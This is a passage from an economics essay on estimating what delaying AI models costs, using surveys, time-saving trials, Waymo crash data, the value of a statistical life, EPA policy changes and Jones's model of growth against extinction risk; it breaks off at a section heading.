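The change between surveys gives a rough idea of what better models are worth. The average value per user rose by $26.50 a month between July 2025 and March 2026. If better models caused the entire rise, eight months of progress were worth about $37 billion a year to the 115 million users, and postponing that progress by three months would have cost them about $9 billion. But the average fell slightly from March to July 2026, although the models presumably did not get worse. New users who care less about AI may have lowered the average. A survey about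 all AI tools can't isolate the value of a single release. A developer could get a better estimate by asking people who have tried the new model what they would pay to keep it instead of the old one.

These surveys also leave out the profits of AI companies, harm to outsiders, and scientific discoveries. The last omission could be the largest if AI leads to much longer lives.

### Counting the hours saved

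The other common way to measure a benefit spread over many people is to count the time they save. The best evidence comes from randomized trials of AI use. In an early trial, published in Science in 2023, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave writing tasks to 453 professionals and let half of them use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took about 40 percent less time, and graders rated their work higher. This trial compares AI with no AI, so it has the same limitation as the surveys. To value a new model, a developer could run a similar trial before release, giving half the participants the new model and half the old one.

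Surveys are cheaper than trials and cover more jobs, but people are poor judges of the time they save. In 2025 the research organisation METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers, who did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. They took 19 percent longer with AI, partly because they had to check and correct its code. Afterwards they believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster. The tools of early 2025 are long out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current models, but the programmers' mistaken belief is still a reason to distrust self-reported savings.

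Survey questions may also measure use of AI rather than time saved. In the March 2026 survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, users said on average that AI supported about 20 percent of their work, but a task can involve AI without taking any less time.

Suppose a trial shows that a new model saves each of 30 million workers ten minutes a week compared with the old one. Over 48 working weeks, this comes to 240 million hours. At $40 an hour in pay and benefits (all these figures are invented), the saving is worth $9.6 billion a year, and a three-month delay costs about $2.4 billion.

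The $40 needs a justification. For decades, transport economists have argued about how to value saved time, because it is often the main benefit of a new road or railway. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* (2016) values time on paid business at 100 percent of what the employer pays, including benefits. It values personal time at 50 percent of hourly household income on local trips and 70 percent on longer trips. In 2015 dollars, that gave $25.40 an hour for business travel and $13.60 for local personal travel. The guidance also recommends testing a range of percentages, from 35 to 60 percent for local personal trips.

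More recent official figures are a little above $20 an hour. The department's 2026 presentation uses $21.80 for people in cars. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives $20.27 as the US health department's default for unpaid time.

The presentation shows how small savings add up. Trains at a level crossing delay 1,000 cars a day by two minutes each, and the cars hold 1.52 people on average. A project that separated the road from the track would save

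(2/60) × 1,000 × $21.80 × 1.52 × 365 = about $403,000 a year

### Objections to putting money on time

Critics doubt that saving a driver two minutes has any value. T4America (2022), an American transport advocacy group, argues that even five minutes saved on a commute is too little for work, a hobby or any other new use, and objects that federal guidance counts savings as short as ten seconds. The same objection can be made to counting small time savings from AI, since a worker who finishes an email three minutes sooner may do nothing useful with the time.

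The U.S. Department of Transportation replies that nobody has found a convincing threshold below which time savings stop mattering. It adds that any large saving is the sum of many small ones. An agency that ignored every saving under five minutes could reject ten projects that each saved commuters four minutes, and so lose a total saving of 40 minutes. This argument seems right for a long series of improvements, and AI models tend to arrive in such a series.

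Saved time has some value even if people spend it looking out of the window. The department counts it as a benefit if people use it for leisure, or simply spend less time on something unpleasant. But the objection is a good reason not to value every saved minute at the full wage. An analyst might value saved time at $40 an hour if people use it to produce more, and at about half that if they use it to rest.

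Analysts cannot tell from national output statistics how much of the saved time is useful. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, an evidence review by the International Center for Law & Economics, cites Diane Coyle and John Lourenze Poquiz, who argue that standard national accounts may miss gains that appear as saved time or better quality. A benefit can therefore be real without showing up in GDP, but an analyst who relies on this argument needs other evidence that the benefit exists.

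Even for paid work, the full wage may overstate the value of saved time. A business traveller with a laptop may already work on the train, so a faster train adds little working time. Britain's Department for Transport (2016) responded to the long debate over business travel by basing its values for the first time on willingness to pay. The equivalent for AI would be to find out how much more employers would pay for the new model than for the old one. That amount should already reflect how much of the saved time they expect to be useful.

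T4America also objects that the value of time rises with household income, so a rich person's hour counts for more. This is only partly true of the federal guidance, which uses one national value for everyone on ordinary roads and railways, whatever their income, but higher values for air travel and high-speed rail, whose passengers have higher incomes. An hour of their business travel time is valued at $63.20, compared with $25.40 on other forms of transport. The department defends the difference by arguing that these passengers choose to pay more for speed and that few of them would otherwise go by road.

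An analyst of AI also has to choose between valuing time at actual wages and using a single value for everyone. At actual wages, an hour saved for a corporate lawyer might count for ten times as much as one saved for a care worker, and delaying a legal model would look far more costly than delaying one that helps with care. A single value avoids this by acting as a crude distributional weight, but it no longer measures what each person would pay.

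Estimates of time saved can easily omit the time other people lose. T4America describes residents who walk 15 minutes out of their way because of a new highway, and complains that planners count every driver's saving but never count those minutes. With AI, the people who lose time are often those who have to check the output. If a consultant saves an hour by letting a model write a report and a client spends 40 minutes finding its mistakes, the net saving is 20 minutes, but a survey of consultants would record an hour.

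These objections reduce the estimated benefit but do not eliminate it. In the example with 30 million workers, suppose that checking takes four of the ten minutes saved, and that workers spend half of the remaining time resting, which is valued at $20 an hour. The cost of the three-month delay then falls from $2.4 billion to about $1.1 billion.

An analyst also has to avoid counting saved work time twice. Nearly half of the AI users in the March 2026 survey used AI for work, so the value they place on it may already include some of that time. If so, adding the value of the hours saved to the consumer surplus would overstate the cost of a delay.

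### Self-driving cars, where the method works well

In the level-crossing example, the project would also prevent 0.7 deaths a year. The department values a statistical life at $13.7 million, so preventing these deaths is worth $9.6 million a year, about 24 times the value of the time saved. When a delay leads to deaths, they can easily account for most of its total cost. Self-driving cars are the best-studied example.

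In *The Enemy of Good*, a RAND study, Kalra and Groves (2017) estimated how many people would die if self-driving cars were kept off the market until they were nearly perfect, as many people then thought they should be. They compared allowing the cars once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of their scenarios in detail.

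In the first scenario, buyers can get cars that are 10 percent safer from 2020. The cars improve with use on the road and are about 90 percent safer by 2035. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives in the United States. In the second scenario, regulators require the cars to be nearly perfect, and they arrive in 2040. People then adopt them faster, so the cars account for 80 percent of all miles driven after 30 years instead of 40, but by 2070 they have saved 580,000 lives, about 520,000 fewer than in the first scenario.

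Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions about adoption, improvement and the safety of ordinary cars. An early launch saved more lives in the long run in all of them, and in the near term in most. This result depends on the assumption that self-driving cars improve mainly by driving on public roads. If developers could improve them just as quickly on test tracks and in simulation, fewer people would die because of the wait. Kalra also warned that a public backlash after a crash could halt the industry, and thought the right time to launch was probably when the cars were somewhere between barely better than the average human driver and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband had co-founded a self-driving vehicle company, and said that neither he nor the company had influenced the report.

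Events followed neither scenario. Nobody sold such cars to the public in 2020, and companies instead introduced driverless taxis one city at a time. The largest published record comes from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The table compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, whoever was at fault.

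| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag inflates in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row means that Waymo's cars had about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58.

Waymo calculated these figures itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with the federal safety regulator, and it publishes the data so that others can check them. The human crash rates come from police records for the same counties, exclude freeways, and give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. For crashes with any injury, Waymo also raised the human rate to account for the roughly 32 percent that people do not report to the police.

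Comparing the taxis with the average human driver may overstate their advantage, because that average includes drunk people and people in old cars without modern safety features. An insurance study of 25 million Waymo miles partly addressed this by comparing the taxis with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and still found 90 percent fewer injury claims. Analysts have also pointed out that the taxis drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz 2026). The record therefore provides little evidence about how safe they would be in snow or on country roads.

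An analyst can use these rates to calculate how many more injury crashes a delay would lead to. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles between April and June 2026. If a regulator had suspended the service for those three months and its passengers had travelled the same distance in human-driven cars, there would have been about 155 more crashes with injuries, including about 10 with serious injuries or deaths. The true figure is lower because some passengers would have walked or stayed at home. But Waymo's taxis would increase the number of injury crashes only if they drove more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced.

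The record also suggests that there were more options in 2017 than the two scenarios imply. By 2026, long before 2040, Waymo's fleet was far more than 10 percent safer after relatively little driving. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, and Waymo has driven less than 0.01 percent of that in its entire history. Most of the lives that such cars could save now depend on how quickly the service expands.

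### What frontier models lack

The analysis of self-driving cars works because crashes are common, but Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because its cars haven't driven far enough for a reliable comparison. Human drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles, so they would have caused about three over the distance Waymo's cars have driven. That is too few to tell whether a fleet with fewer deaths was safer or just lucky. The problem is far worse for a catastrophe caused by a frontier model. The probability of a year without one would be 99.9 percent if the annual chance of a catastrophe were 1 in 1,000, and still 95 percent if it were 1 in 20, so a first year without a catastrophe would do little to show which chance was correct.

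The harm a car can do is also limited. A bad crash kills a few people, and although a software fault could cause many crashes at once, the company could take its taxis off the road. A model that helped someone start a pandemic could kill millions, and recalling the model would not stop the pandemic. RAND's argument that early deployment makes the cars safer sooner depends on society being able to survive the mistakes and learn from them.

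Self-driving cars also do one task that people already do, and miles driven measure how much of it they have done. Waymo can therefore divide crashes by miles and compare the result with human drivers. A frontier model does thousands of tasks, some of which no person could do, and a billion harmless conversations are little evidence about the risk from one user who wants to build a weapon. The method used for cars should also work for some narrower uses of AI, such as reading X-rays, where a hospital could count the model's errors and compare them with its doctors' errors.

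The last difference is that with cars, both sides of the decision consist mostly of deaths and injuries on the road, so the analyst can decide without putting a price on a life. Delaying a frontier model, by contrast, might take a few minutes a week from millions of people and reduce the risk that some of them die. To compare these effects, the analyst has to put a money value on a small change in the risk of death.

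## Putting a money value on risks to life

If 10,000 people each have a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying from a hazard this year, on average one of them will die from it. If each would pay $1,000 to remove the hazard, together they would pay $10 million to prevent that one death. This $10 million is the value of a statistical life (VSL). The life is called "statistical" because nobody knows in advance whose death would be prevented.

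The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses this measure to judge pollution rules. In *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a page of common questions, the agency stresses that the figure is not what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. EPA has proposed quoting the value per one-in-a-million risk instead, so that people stop reading it as the price of an individual. A value of $10 million per life would then be quoted as $10 per person for each one-in-a-million reduction in the risk of death.

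In the earlier example of a model that saves 30 million workers a few minutes a week, a three-month delay cost about $1.1 billion. At $10 million per life, the delay is worth that cost if it prevents at least 110 deaths on average. If the danger is a pandemic that would kill a million Americans, the delay has to reduce the chance of one by at least 110 in a million, or about 1 in 9,000. That lowers each American's risk of death by about 1 in 3 million, the kind of small change the VSL is meant to value.

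### Where the figure comes from

Let V be the value, in units of wellbeing, that a person places on the rest of their life, and let u′(c) be the marginal utility of consumption, meaning the extra wellbeing from one more dollar of spending. A small cut in the risk of death, Δp, raises the person's expected wellbeing by Δp × V. Paying x dollars for it lowers their wellbeing by x × u′(c). The most they would pay makes the two equal:

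x × u′(c) = Δp × V

VSL = x / Δp = V / u′(c)

People therefore pay more for safety when they have more to live for and when they would miss the money less.

Nobody can observe V or u′(c), so economists estimate their ratio from people's choices. Most estimates come from wages. If one job carries an extra 1-in-20,000 yearly risk of death and pays $500 more a year than an otherwise similar job, the workers who take it accept the added risk at a rate of $10 million per life. Otherwise similar jobs are hard to find, so economists adjust for education, industry and region. Other estimates come from surveys that ask people how much they would pay for a given cut in risk.

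EPA's default value of a statistical life is $10.7 million in 2022 dollars. EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation Estimates* (2024) explains that this is the average of a curve fitted to 26 estimates published between 1974 and 1991. Of these, 21 are based on wages and five on surveys, and they range from $1.3 million to $30.2 million. EPA concedes that the estimates may contain considerable measurement error and reflect outdated preferences.

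In *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions* (2025), Viscusi wants agencies to rely on newer wage studies that use a federal census of fatal injuries at work. Studies that used older risk data may overstate the value of a statistical life (VSL) by 70 to 80 percent, partly because of selective publication. Viscusi, who produced several of the estimates on EPA's list, thinks surveys about the risk of death have the same problem and are not a sound basis for policy.

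Other agencies use higher figures. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), updated every year, now gives $14.2 million. For the US health department, Kearsley gives $14.1 million for 2026, with a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million. The round $10 million is somewhat low by current American practice. Across the health department's range, the number of deaths that would justify the three-month delay runs from 51 to 167.

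### Counting years instead of lives

A single VSL gives the same value to preventing the death of a child and preventing the death of someone of 85. Some analysts prefer to value years of life. The health department divides its VSL by the remaining life expectancy of a 40-year-old, which is 40.7 years, or 23.1 years after discounting at 3 percent:

$14.1 million / 23.1 = about $611,000 per year of life

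At a discount rate of 7 percent, only 13.7 discounted years remain, each worth about $1.03 million. Oddly, a higher discount rate makes a year of life more valuable under this method.

A quality-adjusted life-year, or QALY, also accounts for health. A year in full health counts as one, and a year with a serious illness counts as a fraction of one. A 40-year-old can expect 19.5 QALYs, discounted at 3 percent a year, which makes each worth about $726,000.

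Whether an analysis values lives or years of life can decide its conclusion about delaying an AI system. Suppose a delay means that 1,000 elderly patients each die five years earlier than they would have with an AI-designed drug. The loss is $14.1 billion if each life is valued at $14.1 million, but about $2.8 billion if each year of life is valued at $611,000. Switching from lives to years would reduce the estimated cost of a pandemic by a smaller proportion, because a pandemic might kill people of all ages.

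EPA doesn't recommend life-year values, because they assume every year is worth the same, and because the evidence on how the VSL changes with age is mixed. In many wage studies the VSL rises until middle age and then falls, while some surveys find little decline even among people over 70. The agency also notes an ethical worry that such adjustments would justify giving some groups less protection. Viscusi accepts life-years for very short extensions of life but would restrict the use of QALYs, even for nonfatal illnesses. He favours one VSL for everyone.

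Adjusting for youth has also proved difficult. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew 2024 guidance that had doubled the value of reducing risks to children's lives, citing weak evidence and the appearance of inflating benefits to support regulation.

### Large risks and tiny ones

EPA applies the VSL to changes in risk of up to about 1 in 1,000 a year. At the same rate, avoiding a 1 in 100 risk of death would be worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person in the United States. The economist Charles Jones uses this figure to argue for spending heavily to reduce extinction risk. The VSL has no clear meaning when death is nearly certain, because nobody can pay more than they own, and most people would refuse any amount of money offered to them to die.

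It is less clear how large a risk must be before the amount people would pay to avoid it stops being proportional to the risk. *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (2019) describes a medical expert who named the sums they would pay to avoid risks of death between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20. The answers stayed within a factor of two of $20 million per life, even at a risk of 1 in 20, where that rate means paying $1 million. These answers come from only one person, who was presumably well paid.

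Economists can also model the whole trade-off between consumption and risk, instead of assuming that the value of removing a risk rises in proportion to its size. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner who cares about everyone's welfare would give up at least 70 percent of yearly consumption to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. For an American who spends $60,000 a year, that is $42,000 annually, or about $970,000 over the 23.1 discounted years that remain at age 40. Scaling the VSL in proportion to the risk would give $1 million. The close match is partly luck, but it suggests that sums far above a year's income are not absurd if people pay them over a lifetime.

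Compensation may also stop being proportional to risk when the risk is very small. In a 1998 experiment, Olivier Chanel and Graciela Chichilnisky asked subjects whether they would swallow one of a billion identical pills, one of them deadly, for $220,000. At a VSL of $10 million, one cent would be enough compensation. *Risk Aversion and Catastrophic Risks* (2016) reports that about half refused, which implies a VSL of more than $220 trillion for those subjects. They presumably also travel by car, and driving a tenth of a mile is about as dangerous as taking the pill. Their refusals may therefore reveal more about how people answer strange questions than about how they value their lives.

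Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, assumed the opposite pattern when he analysed the chance that a particle accelerator might destroy the planet. He supposed that willingness to pay falls faster than the risk does, and used only $50,000 per life. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) rejects this, arguing that a life does not become less valuable because the risk to it is small. The pill experiment is also evidence against Posner's assumption, though weak. For 8 billion people and a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, the expected loss is $400 million at Posner's value and $80 billion at $10 million per life, so this assumption alone could reverse a decision.

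### Income, borders and people not yet born

Because the VSL rises with income, agencies raise it as the country gets richer. Economists measure this relationship with an elasticity, the percentage increase in the VSL when income rises by 1 percent. The health department assumes 1.0, while the American estimates that Viscusi lists run from 0.25 to 1.4. If AI made everyone five times richer, a VSL of $10 million would grow to $50 million at an elasticity of 1.0 but only to about $22 million at 0.5. An analyst who expects AI to bring great wealth should therefore use a higher VSL for deaths after that change than for deaths today, but that VSL could easily be off by a factor of two.

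The value of a statistical life (VSL) varies between countries because it depends on income. Viscusi notes that EPA's 2022 analysis of climate damage used the American VSL for deaths in the United States and adjusted it for income elsewhere. At an income elasticity of 1.0, a death in a country with a tenth of American income counts for a tenth as much as an American death.

Few AI risks stop at a border, so an analyst has to choose how to value lives in different countries. Herzog (2024), in *Is artificial intelligence a hazardous technology?*, puts the global cost of "normal" AI risks by the end of the century at $1.44 trillion to $4.32 trillion, based on a probability of 0.002 to 0.006 percent. These totals equal 160,000 to 480,000 deaths out of 8 billion people at $9 million each, so Herzog seems to have applied a rich country's value to the whole world. Adjusting for average world income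 would cut the totals to roughly a sixth. Herzog leaves existential risks out of the calculation because he considers them too hard to quantify, and he thinks it reasonable to prohibit the applications that pose them.

The formula also leaves out the value people place on protecting others, because V is the value of the payer's own remaining life. A worker who accepts a dangerous job is likewise not thinking about strangers. EPA notes that people will often pay more when a measure also protects others. The omission matters most for extinction. By the VSL, removing a 1-in-10,000 risk of extinction is worth the same as preventing 800,000 separate accidents that each kill one person, although humanity would survive the accidents and still have a future.

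*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) describes one way extinction differs from individual death. People can partly make up for their own mortality by having children who outlive them, but extinction would kill the children too. People not yet born earn no wages and answer no surveys, so VSL studies can't measure what they would lose. If an analyst adds their losses separately, those losses can easily outweigh everything else in the analysis. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* finds that counting future lives would push the acceptable yearly chance of catastrophe far below 1 in 10²², but acknowledges that such a limit is controversial in many ways.

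### Consent, rights and the reply that every choice implies a price

Some critics reject putting a price on life. The economist Frank Ackerman and the lawyer Lisa Heinzerling argue in *Priceless* (2004) that life, health and nature have no meaningful money value. They say the usual defence of the VSL, that it prices only small risks, fails once an agency multiplies it by a number of deaths, because each death happens to a real person and is not a small risk. Kysar (2011), in *As the VSL Turns*, complains that technical jargon in EPA's debates over the figure obscures moral decisions.

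Using wages to value risks to life raises a problem of consent. A roofer gets extra pay for the danger and can look for other work, though some roofers have few alternatives. A person endangered by an AI model may never have used it and gets nothing for bearing the risk. EPA lists eight features that affect how people see a risk, including whether it is voluntary, familiar, controllable or catastrophic. An AI disaster would differ from a fall off a roof on nearly all of them. Studies generally find that voluntariness, control and responsibility affect how people value safety, but they disagree on the direction and size of the effect, so analysts have no reliable multiplier for adjusting values based on wages.

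Another objection is that imposing a risk on people may violate their rights. If a company knew that its model would kill a particular person, it could not justify the release by showing that users would gain $20 million. Yet every driver puts other people at some small risk without asking them, and few people think this violates anyone's rights. Releasing a risky AI model falls somewhere between these cases. The VSL can't determine where, because it measures how much people would pay to reduce their own risk, not whether someone else may put them at risk.

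Defenders reply that regulators put a price on life whether or not they state one. A regulator deciding whether to adopt a $500 million rule that would save ten lives is in effect deciding whether a life is worth at least $50 million. Without a stated figure, a government may spend $50 million per life saved on one hazard and ignore another where $1 million would save a life, so more people die than if the same money were spent differently. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein adds in *Valuing Life* (2014) that when the people a rule protects also pay for it, making them buy more safety than they want does not help them.

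Sunstein's argument works well for drinking water, where customers pay for the filter through their bills. It is weaker for AI, because much of the risk may fall on people who neither pay for the precautions nor use the product. The point about implied prices is harder to reject, particularly when people will die whichever option the regulator chooses, as they might if a delay held up both a dangerous capability and a new drug. But the fact that a decision implies a price doesn't make willingness to pay the right way to set it. A rule against killing a named person for profit implies an extremely high price, for example, but nobody arrived at that rule by adding up costs and benefits.

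### What happened when EPA dropped the number

In January 2026 EPA stopped giving money values to the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine particles. It announced the change in its *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026), which covers a rule for new gas turbines, and said it would report only tons of emissions until it trusted its models enough to value the benefits again. The agency argued that its old estimates had given the public a false sense of precision. It particularly criticised multiplying each ton by a national average benefit, since the harm from a ton depends on local weather and how many people live nearby.

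Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) write in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* that reducing deaths from these two pollutants has provided most of the benefits of all federal regulation for several decades. When EPA tightened its standard for fine particles in 2024, it expected to prevent up to 4,500 early deaths in 2032 and to produce net benefits of up to $46 billion. Valued at about $10 million each, the prevented deaths account for nearly all of that. The agency estimated that complying would cost $590 million, according to Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026).

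The turbine rule tightens the limit on nitrogen oxides for some turbines and loosens it for certain large, efficient ones. The analysis shows a net saving to industry of $34 million to $87 million at a 3 percent discount rate. Its yearly figures to 2032, added together, show that total emissions could fall by 765 tons or rise by 220 tons. Because the savings are in dollars and the emissions are in tons, a reader can't tell whether the rule does more good than harm.

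A break-even calculation helps a little. The analysis includes 30 years of fuel savings from the efficient turbines but counts their extra emissions only until 2032. If those emissions also continue for 30 years, and the analyst discounts tons at 3 percent, the same rate as dollars, the looser limit has a net benefit only if a ton does less than about $11,000 of harm. To judge whether it does, a reader needs the estimate of harm per ton that the agency removed.

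The Regulatory Review's *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (2026) describes the decision as effectively giving these health effects no monetary value. An EPA spokesperson told Axios that not monetizing a health effect does not mean ignoring it. Hubbell and Krupnick answer that costs are uncertain too, yet the EPA reported them in dollars and devoted only six lines to their uncertainty. They add that the EPA had published ranges and sensitivity tests for decades, so it did not have to choose between a single number and none.

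It is harder to show that the change altered any decision. The final rule cuts emissions by significantly less than the Biden administration's proposal, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *EPA Weakens New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion and Gas Turbines*, but the new administration might have weakened the proposal even without the change. Jeff Holmstead, who ran EPA's air office under George W. Bush, told Axios that the agency had mostly used its benefit figures to win support for rules, and that he did not expect the new policy to change any rule's outcome. If Holmstead is right, the change mainly hurts the public, who can no longer see in the agency's own analysis what a decision costs them.

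Outsiders have since published their own estimates. In *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (Resources for the Future, November 2026), Neal Fann, Daniel Mork and Bryan Hubbell estimate that recent and proposed rollbacks of vehicle and power plant standards will cause 95,000 premature deaths between 2032 and 2050. For the power plant repeal alone, they value the lost health benefits at more than twice EPA's estimate of the cost savings. Hubbell helped to develop the methods that EPA dropped, so their paper is not an independent test of those methods. EPA's head, Lee Zeldin, told Congress in May that the agency was working on a more precise way to price health benefits (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Crafting New Way to Tally Health Benefit Costs, Zeldin Says*, 2026).

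An analysis of an AI rule could easily become lopsided in the same way. The cost of six months of tests is fairly easy to estimate, but how much they would reduce the risk of disaster is much less certain than the harm from soot. California's analysis of its rules for automated decisions already had this problem, because it put a dollar value on the costs but not on the benefits. An analyst who distrusts every estimate of the benefit can still use break-even analysis.

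### The argument that costly AI rules cause deaths

Some opponents of regulation argue that a rule can cause deaths by making the country poorer, because people with less money buy fewer smoke detectors and put off seeing a doctor. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Important question* applies this argument to federal requirements for AI. The institute, a think tank that campaigns for less regulation, estimates that one person dies for roughly every $75 million of lost income. By that estimate, a rule that costs more than this per life saved causes more deaths than it prevents.

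The threshold, the loss of income that leads to one death, depends on the VSL. Suppose people spend a share s of each extra dollar on reducing their risk of death, and that this spending prevents one death for each VSL spent. Then the threshold is VSL/s. With a VSL of $10 million, a threshold of $75 million means that people spend about 13 cents of each extra dollar on safety and health.

In the institute's example, a rule costs $1 billion now and saves 50 lives in five years. Dividing $1 billion by the $75 million threshold gives about 13 deaths from lost income, so the rule still saves far more lives than are lost. But the institute assumes that $750 million of the cost would otherwise have gone into investments growing at 7 percent a year, while the threshold rises by 2 percent a year. It concludes that deaths from lost income cancel the 50 saved lives after about ten years. This doesn't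 seem to follow from those numbers. After ten years the lost investment would have grown to about $1.48 billion and the threshold to $91 million, which gives around 20 deaths in all, and the total would take more than 30 years to reach 50.

Even with a correct calculation, the argument adds little to an ordinary benefit-cost analysis. A rule that costs $50 million per life saved passes the institute's test but fails an ordinary analysis, which values each life at $10 million to $14 million. An ordinary analysis also counts each lost dollar in full, including the 13 cents that people would have spent on safety. Adding the deaths caused by that lost spending as a separate cost would count those 13 cents twice.

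The evidence that lost income causes deaths is also weaker than a single threshold suggests. Rich people live longer than poor people, but partly because illness reduces earnings. Lotteries avoid that problem because they make people richer at random. In a 2016 study of Swedish lottery players, David Cesarini and colleagues found no evidence that winning reduced adults' risk of death. Christopher Ruhm found in 2000 that American death rates fell by about half a percent when unemployment rose by one percentage point. These findings don't rule out a long-run effect, because Sweden has public health care, recessions end, and economic growth pays for hospitals and medical research over decades. But they are good reasons not to treat 13 deaths per $1 billion as an established fact.

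By this threshold, the $835 million first-year cost of California's rules on automated decisions corresponds to about 11 deaths. Many delays with the same total cost would correspond to fewer deaths, because much of what users lose is consumer surplus rather than income. Someone who waits three months for a better free chatbot can still afford the same safety equipment, such as a smoke detector. If the delay holds up a drug or a safer car, the analyst can estimate the resulting deaths directly, without the argument about income.

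## Weighing economic growth against the risk of extinction

So far the benefits of AI have been minutes saved, better products and safer cars. But some economists think that if AI can do research by itself, economic growth might rise from about 2 percent a year to 10 percent, and incomes would double every seven years instead of every 35. If that AI might also kill everyone, an analyst has to ask how large a risk of extinction to accept for that growth. Valuing each death at $10 million doesn't settle this, because people who become many times richer will value both money and life differently.

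*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), later published in an economics journal in 2024, uses two small models to weigh economic growth from AI against the risk of extinction. The risk figures are invented. Jones wanted to find out which assumptions matter most, and doesn't claim to show whether AI development should stop.

### Growth for a limited time

In the first model, a planner who cares about everyone's welfare chooses how many years, T, to use the AI. Consumption grows at a rate g while the AI runs, and each year of use carries a chance δ of killing everyone:

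Consumption per person = c₀e^(gT)

Chance of survival = e^(−δT)

One more year of use raises everyone's future consumption by a fraction g. It also costs them, with probability δ, all their future years of life. Let v be the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. The planner should continue as long as δv is less than g, and stop when

v = g/δ

If 40 remaining years of life are worth $10 million, each year is worth $250,000. That is about six times the $40,000 that Jones takes as average American consumption, so v is about 6 today. If the AI brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk, g/δ is 10, and the planner uses the AI until people are rich enough for v to reach 10. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, g/δ is 5, which is already below v, so the planner never uses the AI.

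The time v takes to rise from 6 to 10 depends on relative risk aversion, γ. When consumption doubles, the value of another dollar falls to half its previous level if γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), a quarter if γ is 2, and an eighth if γ is 3. People who value an extra dollar less will pay more dollars for a year of life, so v rises faster when γ is higher.

| γ | Years of use | Final consumption, as a multiple of today's | Chance of extinction |
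|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, v is 6 plus the natural logarithm of consumption, c, where today's consumption is 1. It reaches 10 only when consumption has grown by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, and by then the planner has run a one-in-three risk of extinction. When γ is 2, v equals 7c − 1, which reaches 10 after consumption has grown by 57 percent.

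Rich and poor people would also choose differently. With γ at 2, someone with average American consumption should accept a yearly risk of up to 1.7 percent in return for 10 percent growth. The limit is 4 percent for someone with half that consumption and 0.8 percent for someone with twice as much.

### A single gamble, with or without longer lives

The second model is closer to a decision about deployment. The planner either uses the AI or never does. If the planner uses it, everyone dies at once with probability δ, and otherwise growth is faster for ever. For γ above 1, and with today's population and consumption both set to 1, total welfare is

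U = ū/(ρ − b + m) − 1/[(γ − 1)(ρ − b + m + (γ − 1)g)]

where ū is the most wellbeing anyone can get from a year of life, however rich they are, ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts future wellbeing, b is the birth rate and m is the death rate. The largest acceptable risk is

δ* = 1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI)

Jones sets ρ − b at 1 percent and m at 1 percent, so the first denominator is 0.02. When γ is 2, ū has to be 7 to match the observed value of life. Then

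Without AI, 2 percent growth: 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325

With AI, 10 percent growth: 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 341.7

δ* = 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9 percent

The gain is small because wellbeing has a ceiling. An average American already gets 6 of the possible 7 units from a year of life, so more wealth can add at most a sixth. Even if AI made consumption infinite overnight, welfare would rise only to 350, and the acceptable risk only to 7.1 percent. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, since each doubling of consumption adds as much wellbeing as the last, so endless growth would justify a very large risk of extinction.

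The answer changes again if AI also helps people live longer. Suppose it halves the death rate, which in this model raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the largest acceptable risk in each case.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
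| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra dollars do, so the planner can trade them directly against the risk of losing all remaining years. When γ is 2, an AI that halved the death rate and did nothing for growth would justify a risk of about 26 percent, so nearly all of the 29 percent comes from longer lives. Anyone who uses the 29 percent figure to defend a release needs evidence that the system would roughly double human life expectancy, which is a much stronger claim than saying it would help find new drugs.

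A planner who cares more about the future accepts less extinction risk if AI leaves death rates unchanged, but far more if AI halves them. Jones lowers ρ − b to −0.45 percent and again lets AI make consumption infinite. With γ at 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if death rates stay the same, but rises from 30 to 91 percent if they halve. Halving death rates lowers the effective discount rate from 0.55 to 0.05 percent, which makes a constant, permanent flow of wellbeing worth 11 times as much. Part of this increase comes from a population that grows forever because fewer people die. With a fixed number of births and no discounting, doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50 percent.

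### Which value of risk aversion to believe

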